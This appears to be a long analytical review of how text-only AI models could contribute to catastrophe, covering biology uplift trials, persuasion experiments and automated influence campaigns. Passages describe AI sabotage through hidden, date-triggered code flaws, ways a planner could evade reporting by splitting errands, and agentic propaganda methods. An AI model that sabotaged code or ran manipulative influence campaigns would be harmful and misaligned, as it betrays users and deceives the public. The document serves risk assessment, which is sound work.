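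A planner can replace people who refuse, but each refusal adds to the risk that someone reports the request. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one person in ten would agree to an errand and that each person who refuses has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. Asking thirty people gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one who agrees, but about 27 will refuse, and the chance that at least one of them reports the request is about 75 percent. A careful planner would therefore split the work into errands that look innocent, such as delivering a sealed box, so that the people asked would have nothing to report.

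A text-only model would have trouble even starting such a plan, because it cannot contact anyone and must wait for suitable people to write to it. Without stored notes, it also cannot know whether a courier it recruited yesterday delivered the box. A person could keep track of the plan and consult the model along the way, but then that person would be directing the plan and the model would be helping with misuse.

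### Flawed code and advice

1. A model produces code or advice with a serious flaw, by mistake or through sabotage.
2. People use it in systems that matter.
3. Their checks miss the flaw.
4. The flaw causes failures in many places, or in one place where the damage cannot be contained.

Therefore people can bring about a catastrophe by following instructions that they believe to be sound.

The sabotaged version is the "poison pill" of the oracle literature. The accidental version requires only that people trust an AI system beyond its capabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this overreliance and attributes it partly to fluent language, which leads people to assume the system has human-like understanding.

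However, serious work gets checked. Programmers run tests, read each other's code and release changes to a few users first, and engineers have to sign off a bridge. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw with probability 0.2, all three miss it with probability 0.008. But if all three rely on the same model, which misses the flaw with probability 0.2 and gives each of them the same answer, the probability is back to 0.2. Tests are also worse at finding sabotage than accidents, because ordinary mistakes tend to show up in ordinary use, while a saboteur can hide a fault that appears only on a certain date or under a rare combination of conditions.

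A flaw would also have to spread widely. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models. But a fault that appears everywhere at once is easy to notice, and engineers can often repair all the copies once they understand the first failure. The argument is therefore stronger for damage that is irreversible by then than for software that a company can restore from a recent backup.

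### Handing over decisions

1. Models come to give better or cheaper advice than people's own judgement.
2. People and organisations follow that advice in more and more decisions.
3. They lose the skills and institutions they would need to decide for themselves.
4. When they want the decisions back, they can no longer take them.

Therefore humanity could lose control of its future without any single disaster.

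*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which people outsource decisions to AI until deciding for themselves only brings worse results, and institutions then begin to resist human decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds an economic mechanism. Companies that replace people with AI grow richer and use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. This could happen even if no AI seeks power and every system does what its designers intend.

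The loss might be hard to see, because people could still vote and sign documents. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes people who keep their votes and formal authority but no longer have the expertise or social standing to contest a machine's decision. A text-only model could contribute to this loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. A lawyer who ignores a chatbot's advice might lose clients to one who follows it, even though a human signs every letter in both offices.

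Sienicki and Sienicki object that delegation alone does not show that people have been disempowered. They may still have effective rights to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. *Who's in Charge?* likewise holds that deferring to a model is not in itself a problem. People already defer to doctors and accountants, and can usually switch to a different one.

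So the argument depends on whether it becomes so difficult or expensive to stop relying on the model that nobody will do it. We can partly test this. A hospital that can still run its wards for a week with the model switched off has kept the ability to decide, however often it follows the model's advice. If the staff who knew how to run the wards without the model have retired and nobody has trained replacements, the right to overrule it is of little practical use.

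### Catastrophe without agency in the model

A familiar account of AI risk, which Sienicki and Sienicki trace to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith among others, concerns highly capable systems whose plans may favour gaining power. Most of the five arguments do not need such a system. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy, and that neither consciousness nor hostility is necessary.

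Most of these arguments don't assume that the model plans anything. In a weapons project, the user can do all the planning. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had no aims of its own, and the people who built and released it supplied the strategy. A propagandist can supply the aim of a persuasion campaign. Flawed code can cause harm without anyone planning it, and people can lose control of decisions through millions of reasonable choices. Directing people is the exception, because someone or something must keep track of the plan.

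A test showing that a model has no goals would therefore rule out only some of these routes. Routes that rely on human planners are also limited, because one person can supervise only so many operations, and each exchange with a chatbot takes time and may leave a record with the company that runs it. Tools loosen that limit, because an agent can carry out many steps between instructions.

The multiplicative model suits projects with a goal and a series of steps, but not a gradual loss of control, which has no attempts to count and no moment of success. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against using one formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access for every route to catastrophe, because these factors matter differently in each.

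### Which premises tools change

In the table, tools "remove" a premise if the harm no longer depends on it, and "strengthen" one if they make it more likely to be true.

| Argument | Premise that tools remove | Premise that tools strengthen | Premise that tools leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon or cyberattack | A person carries out the digital steps | The help reaches the step at which most attempts fail, if that step is digital | Somebody wants to do mass harm; for a weapon, somebody obtains materials and does the physical work |
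| Persuading very many people | People come to the model and start the conversation | The messages reach very many people | Reading changes beliefs, and the new beliefs lead to disastrous acts |
| Directing people | A person passes on the instructions and keeps track of the plan | People agree to help, since an agent can find and pay them | The plan is harmful, and those who see through it do not stop it |
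| Flawed code and advice | A person chooses to run the code or follow the advice | The flaw escapes notice, because the work moves faster and fewer people read it | The model's output contains a serious flaw |
| Handing over decisions | A person approves each decision | Delegation saves enough time and money to spread | People lose the means of taking the decisions back |

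## Trials of novices given a chatbot for biology

The argument about weapons assumes that a model's advice gets people past steps where they would otherwise fail. Researchers have tested this in biology. They give novices, people with little or no training in the field, a task that resembles part of a dangerous project, and see whether those who can also ask a chatbot do better.

### How an uplift trial works

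In the standard design, researchers randomly assign participants to a control group, which may use the internet but no language models, or a treatment group, which may also use one or more models. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar in talent, patience and previous knowledge, so a large difference in success is probably due to the models. Researchers must also keep the control group from using models, which has become harder because search engines now show AI summaries above their results.

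Researchers must then decide how to measure success. Asking participants questions with known answers is cheapest. Participants can also write a plan, which experts grade without knowing who had access to a model, but a plan the experts rate highly may still fail in practice. Laboratory trials test whether participants can do the work itself, using harmless materials in place of dangerous ones, but they are slow and expensive. The largest such trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to METR, which tests AI systems.

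Some models in these trials could search the web, so not all were strictly text-only. In the laboratory trials, though, people did all the physical work.

The earliest tests were small and used models that are now obsolete. In a classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues in 2023, chatbots gave non-scientists information with both legitimate and dangerous uses, but the exercise had no control group. The research institute RAND then had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a model and some without. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, as recounted in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). This p-value means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, with 50 biologists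 and 50 students, found slightly higher scores with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of physical work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

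The control group had 76 people and the treatment group 77. The treatment group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous questions about biology, so those classifiers cannot explain a poor result. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

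The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid as a warm-up, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the "core sequence", which models how somebody might build a virus from its genetic code. The laboratory had all the equipment, but nobody explained how to use it or which method to follow. The participants had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

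Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the core sequence as their main measure. Four people with models completed it, as did five without. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, also reports the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
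| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of the differences in the core tasks or in measuring RNA was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and people with models also finished that task about six days earlier. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 percent of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 percent of those without, a statistically significant difference. But excluding people who attended fewer sessions loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because the people excluded may have differed between the groups.

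Models seem to have helped people get further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of these were completed by a larger share of the treatment group than of the control group. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17.) In a statistical analysis, the probability that models helped people progress was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Someone who completes an early step has a chance at all the later ones, so an early lead can last to the end of the task.

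Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Why a moderate effect could go unnoticed

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. A group of 75 is large enough to detect a difference of that size but too small when only about 6 percent of people succeed.

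If models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the control group's rate of 6.6 percent implies that nine or ten of the 77 people with models would have been expected to finish, instead of five. Luck can easily hide a difference of four or five people. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

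They therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These intervals are consistent with language models somewhat reducing a novice's chances of success or doubling them, but a fivefold gain would be very hard to reconcile with the data. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

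The completions also show how correlation between steps affects the chance of finishing them all. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who both produced the virus and assembled the DNA had finished the core sequence. In the control group, 12 percent produced the virus and 18 percent assembled the DNA. If the two successes were independent, about 2 percent of the group, or one or two people, would have done both, but five people did. A threat model that multiplied the two rates would have underestimated this group by a factor of three.

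### Biology at a computer

The results look very different when novices only answer questions and write code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with models or without.

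Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which is a little larger here than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a factor of about three and a half. That is a large gain, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

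Access to models raised novices' average score from 0.05 to 0.28 on a test of practical virology, and from 0.10 to 0.41 on a test about human pathogens. On both tests, novices with models outscored experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models. Experts still scored higher on a test of general molecular biology. Models failed to raise scores only on a long virology exercise, where novices without them did slightly better (0.58 against 0.53). All the participants in that exercise had received the scientific paper describing the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having a model. If so, models help on other tests partly by finding the right source.

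Only ten people in the trial answered the written questions, and they knew whether they were using a model, so their expectations may have affected their effort. Zhang and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. Nearly 90 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting around safeguards, but many of the questions may never have triggered one. The virology test, for instance, leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

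Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.49 and novices with models scored 0.25. On a test of practical research skills, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. On the pathogen test, novices with models matched the average model. They beat the best model on a broad collection of very difficult questions, but a few participants had found that test's questions posted online, which makes the result hard to interpret.

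### A pilot and several planning trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task that biologists do routinely. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are weak evidence of what novices can do on their own. The paper counts three control participants as successful after a second attempt, but it reports only one succeeding at first and one more later.

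The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people used the chatbots. In preparatory sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch and speak. They expected beginners to prefer it, but people found it distracting and went back to reading text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model did not make this mistake, but some participants complained that they lost time sifting through its long answers.

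Anthropic's results changed as its models improved. In 2024 it tested people on basic biological procedures and found no evidence that Claude helped, according to *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a report by the Brazilian news site Último Segundo. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons, using either the internet alone or a Claude model without its usual protections. People using the Claude 4 models, particularly Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer errors that the expert graders considered important. Anthropic then released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons.

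This is a precautionary judgement, and the trial behind it cannot show that anyone could have carried out one of the plans. Trials of this kind have also been very small, and Zhang and colleagues mention earlier ones with as few as eight to ten participants.

A much larger planning study by Amazon found less evidence that a model helped. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with a little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, 139 of them in biology. Some planned with an unreleased model from the start, some planned without it, and some planned without it and then used it to revise their work the next day. Experts who did not know which plans involved the model graded them for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

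In biology, Gupta and colleagues found no "material uplift", which they defined strictly as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and they no longer did after Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters. The experts rated the model's instructions as equal to a specialist's in 19 percent of the biology plans it had helped with, so good instructions did not reliably produce much better plans. Amazon was testing its own model, but it published its criteria in enough detail for others to dispute them.

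### Why the laboratory and the computer disagree

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Hong and colleagues did not. Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the quality of the models cannot explain the difference.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the results are expressed. Accuracy in the computer trial rose by about 12 percentage points from a very low starting point. Success at growing cells rose by almost 14 points, but more than half the control group had managed that task anyway, so a similar gain gives a ratio of only 1.25. The two trials' results still differ, however, because none of the other laboratory tasks improved by more than about six points, and one became slightly worse.

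The pattern across the tasks is a poor fit for the common explanation that novices lack tacit knowledge, and so can read a perfect description of a technique and still do it badly. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet models seem to have helped most there. They did not help with assembling DNA, much of which involves choosing the right components before starting lab work. The explanation does have some support, since the popularity of YouTube suggests that people learned more from watching somebody do the work than from reading about it.

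Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and also found frequent bad advice, so a lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Better models may well stop recommending the wrong materials, though they will not make anyone's hands steadier.

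Novices may also ask poor questions. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model identify what was wrong. Some participants hardly used the models at all. Those who used them more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which seems to count against the idea that more practice with a chatbot would have solved the problem. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because people who were struggling had more reason to ask for help, so heavy users could have had mediocre average results even if every answer helped them.

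Finally, the expert who wrote a test question has already noticed what matters, described it in the correct terms and left out the rest, so the person answering doesn't have to. A beginner looking at a cloudy tube may not know whether the cloudiness is a problem or what to call it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes a similar criticism of tests built on images chosen for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. A laboratory project also requires many correct decisions in a row, whereas a mistake on one test question doesn't affect the next.

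Bad advice and badly posed questions probably explain more of the gap than the tacit-knowledge account suggests, though the trials do not show how much each contributed. The laboratory trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants did not have to build a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention or join the separate tasks into one procedure. But it was harder in others, because they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

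### The person as a bottleneck

An uplift trial measures a model and its user together, so a low score may reflect either of them. The computer trial makes it possible to estimate roughly how much gets lost between the two. Let m be the share of questions that a model answers correctly on its own, k the share of those correct answers that a novice keeps, and w the share of its wrong answers that the novice corrects. The novice's score with the model is then

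m · k + (1 − m) · w.

On the molecular biology test, the models' score alone (m) was 0.49, and the combined score of novices using models was 0.25. The novices therefore kept at most about half of the models' right answers, and fewer if they corrected any wrong ones. On the test of research skills, they kept at most 70 percent. These figures are rough because the participants did not always consult the models that were scored alone, and may not have asked them every question.

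Most of the novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking makes sense for people who know enough to recognise a mistake, but a novice may reject the correct answer because a wrong one sounds more plausible. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred to the models more tended to do better. The finding is uncomfortable because deferring also removes any protection that careful reading gives against bad advice.

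For work done entirely on a computer, removing the novice may improve the result, because an agent that can look things up, run software and act on its own answers doesn't need a beginner to choose among them. A trial showing that novices gain little from a chatbot would therefore not show that the same model is harmless as an agent. However, the agent would have to formulate the questions that a test supplies, and it could fail at this as a novice does.

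In the laboratory, the 77 people with models limited what the models could help achieve, but they also did all the physical work, such as growing cells. An agent would need automated equipment or a human intermediary to replace them. More skilled people could also ease this limit, but there is less evidence about them. METR points out that experts are harder to recruit and that success at original research is harder to measure.

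### Newer models and agents

METR counted four new leading models that appeared while the laboratory trial was running, and it recommends repeating such trials about every six months. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' advice on the laboratory tasks became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In one example, an older model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and a 2026 model recommended the correct ones. This suggests that a repeat of the trial might show a larger effect, but nobody can tell from the advice alone whether novices would follow it successfully.

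The scores of models working alone have also kept rising. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models, without tools, on a July 2026 version of the pathogen test, and all scored between 48 and 61 percent. The reference score for human experts was 31 percent. The novices in the computer trial had reached 41 percent on an earlier version of the test, using some of the best commercial models of 2025. Anyone with enough computing power can now run a model that would probably answer more questions correctly than those novices did with a model's help.

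Trials with novices have not kept up with new models. The laboratory and computer trials used models that are now more than a year old, and Gupta and colleagues do not name the model they tested. Test scores cannot replace trials of newer models. Reflection AI cautions that the virology test, for example, does not directly measure how much a model's help improves a user's laboratory work.

The published trials have also mostly given novices a chatbot to consult, so they do not measure how much further a novice would get with an agent that did the computer work. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests how well models operate protein-design software, proposes comparing people with and without such help as future work. Developers are also testing models without novices. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026),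 describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out on its own.

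## Experiments on persuasion

The biology trials tested whether people can carry out a model's advice. The argument about persuading very many people depends on whether conversations with a model change what people believe and do. Persuasion is cheaper to test because each participant needs only a computer and a few minutes, so the experiments are much larger.

### How researchers measure persuasion

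Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The treatment group then talks to a model that has instructions to argue for the statement, while the control group has a neutral conversation or none. Afterwards everybody rates the statement again. With random assignment, the effect is

effect = mean final rating with persuasion − mean final rating without it.

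Researchers report the persuasive effect in percentage points. An effect of ten points means that the average rating ended up ten points higher on the scale, for instance at 55 instead of 45, not that one person in ten changed sides.

Some tests instead ask people how persuasive a text seems. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that these judgements rarely match a text's real effect on opinion. They therefore criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such judgements when it assessed its o1 model.

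A rating taken straight after a conversation doesn't show whether participants will keep their new opinion or act on it. Some researchers therefore ask them again weeks or months later, and a few experiments also count signatures or donations.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions they tested, the average effect on opinions was 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

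Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more, since two same-sized versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models and made a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist would therefore not necessarily need a leading company's model.

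Tailoring arguments to the listener, which many people fear, added less than half a point on average. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence helped much more. This instruction produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also beat the other strategies tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points on average.

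These gains came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81 percent of the models' claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 percent of claims inaccurate.

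The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent its evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It may simply be hard to produce more than twenty relevant claims in a few minutes without getting some wrong.

### Against debaters and canvassers

People also change each other's minds, so a chatbot adds most to the risk if it persuades better or more cheaply than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well leading models and several groups of people persuaded participants in text chats about ten British policies. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

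The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
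| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, the average number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

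The chat software also prevented people from pasting in text. Canvassers with a file of prepared answers might have closed some of the gap, and the experiment did not test how they would do on a doorstep. But a real campaign has no reason to slow its AI down, and the participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

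### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions only helps someone planning a disaster if those people then act differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to give their name and email address on a separate page. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

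In one test in the study with the debaters, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

In the petition experiments, the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations in the first experiment, though with so few combinations, a true correlation of about 0.5 in either direction would still be compatible with the data. But the instruction to supply facts, which was the best for changing opinions, was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures in the second experiment (16.2 points). A combination of all the strategies did best (23.7 points).

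Opinions shifted most among people who did not already support the cause, but signatures rose most among those who did. A campaign that wants action may therefore gain more by approaching sympathisers than by converting opponents. This matters for catastrophic risk because some disasters need only a small group of willing people. But signing a petition is legal, respectable and quick, so these experiments are poor evidence that a chatbot could get people to take part in something dangerous or criminal.

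### How long the effects last

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for lasting effects. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which presented evidence against it, while a control group talked about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months.

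In 2026 the journal Science published an expression of concern about the paper by Costello and colleagues. According to a notice by Phelan for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a programming error had added extra rows to the public data. They released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and still report a reduction of about 20 percent that lasted two months.

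*Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the basic effect persisted through many changes to the experiment, such as shorter replies or telling participants that the AI was trying to persuade them. Only forbidding the AI to use factual evidence and arguments weakened the effect substantially.

Political opinions have proved less stable.

| Experiment | Delay | Share of the AI's immediate effect that remained |
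|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues (immigration policy) | Five weeks | 38–57%, depending on the measure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (opinions) | 5 to 10 months | About 15% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (donations) | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason for the contrast with conspiracy theories is that people rarely hear new evidence for a factual claim after seeing it refuted, while news and friends continue to influence their opinions about policy.

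A single conversation is a poor model of how people use chatbots, though. Let d be the effect of one conversation and s the share of it that remains when the next one takes place. If every conversation works as well as the first, the effect after many of them approaches

d + ds + ds² + … = d / (1 − s).

With d = 10 points and s = 0.4, roughly the figures for one month, monthly conversations would keep opinions nearly 17 points from where they started. Assuming that every conversation has the same effect is generous, because the model would run out of new arguments and the most persuadable listeners would have little further to move. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research, so it is unclear whether the effects add up at all.

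### From an experiment to a whole population

Researchers paid people to take part in these experiments, but political campaigns have to win people's attention before they can persuade anyone. Chen and colleagues therefore separate receiving a message from accepting it. In their survey experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a person or a campaign advertisement. They then used advertisements on Meta's platforms to invite people to talk to a chatbot. Even when offered $1, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (less than 1 percent) wrote at least two messages.

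Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and video advertising $100. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect in real life while the video would keep only 1 percent. The 1 percent was the lowest of twelve experts' guesses for video, and the median was 14 percent. If both kept 14 percent, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and a chatbot advertised without payment more than $500. That probably underestimates the chatbot's effect, since people who choose to talk to one are at least attentive. Still, the estimate gives little support to the claim that chatbots are cheaper.

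Newer models may be more persuasive than the two Claude models in that study. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, and describes chatbots as a powerful alternative to them. But even a more persuasive model can't change people's minds if they don't stay to read its arguments.

A company that already has a popular chatbot is in a different position, because its users come to it unprompted, and some of them ask about politics. A rough estimate of the lasting change in average opinion is

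share of people reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts.

Based on the figures from the longest follow-up, an outside campaign that reached 1 percent of a population would change average opinion by about 0.02 points. A chatbot that argued for the same policy with half the population would change it by about one point, far less than the mass change of belief that a catastrophe would require. The chatbot estimate assumes that it argues as hard as the models in the experiments, and many users would notice if it did.

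Opposing campaigns may also cancel each other out, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company supplying the model to both sides could still favor one by deciding which positions the model will argue for. The danger then depends less on how persuasive the model is than on how few companies control the conversation, and it is greatest where a government can stop people from using a rival chatbot or hearing the other side.

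### What tools would add

In these experiments, the model only wrote text. People recruited the participants, brought them to a chat window, paid them and measured the results. An agent with suitable tools could take over much of this work. It could search for likely sympathisers, open accounts, write to people who had not asked for a conversation, and buy advertisements.

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) describes three stages of such automation. In the first, people direct everything the model writes. In the second, agents react to trends and hashtags on their own, though people may still choose the targets and tactics. In the third, the system also drops messages and invented personalities that do badly and uses more of those that do well. According to the paper, small models should suit this work because an operator can run them on private hardware, where no AI company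 can cut off access.

These tools would mainly increase exposure, which is where the chatbot in the Meta test did worst, so they might add more to a campaign than a more eloquent model would. Platforms would still check identities and block suspicious accounts, and people could still easily ignore a stranger's message.

An agent posing as a person would also have to write like one. In the study with the debaters, participants rated the AI as more human when it replied more slowly and briefly, but it was then no longer more persuasive than the best people. Such an agent could still hold thousands of conversations at once, so its advantage would come from the number of conversations rather than from skill.

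Adjusting a campaign to its results can be difficult when the goal is to change opinions. The model that picked persuasive replies was trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which researchers had asked people's opinions before and after. An agent on a social network mostly sees replies, clicks and shares, and it could get better at provoking these without changing anybody's mind. If the goal is to get people to donate or sign up for something, the agent can count the successes directly.

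### Tests of automated campaigns

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of whether the company's models can plan and run a multi-step influence campaign on their own. With safeguards, the models refused nearly every task. Without them, only the two newest models at the time, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

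*Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, describes a test in which the model had tools for a simulated social network that included moderators and opponents. One task was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and another was to inflame divisions within a country. Mythos Preview met 59.5 percent of the criteria for the first and 42.1 percent for the second, compared with 54.4 and 33.7 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6. It was weak at managing networks of false identities and coordinating their posts, which are the parts of a campaign that a text-only model cannot do at all.

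Meeting these criteria does not show that the posts would change opinions, because no real people saw them. *IO Factory* (2026) comes closer to measuring changes in opinion. It gives agents accounts on a simulated platform and measures how far a simulated population moves towards the campaign's goal, then subtracts the movement in a matching run without the campaign. This control is needed because simulated populations can change by themselves. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), simulated populations consistently lost diversity of opinion, and a campaign's effect depended on when its opponent acted. Some of the campaigning agents failed to argue for their assigned side.

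The simulated citizens are also language models, and they may respond to arguments quite differently from people. They process whatever text the simulation gives them, so they are even less likely than paid participants to ignore an argument.

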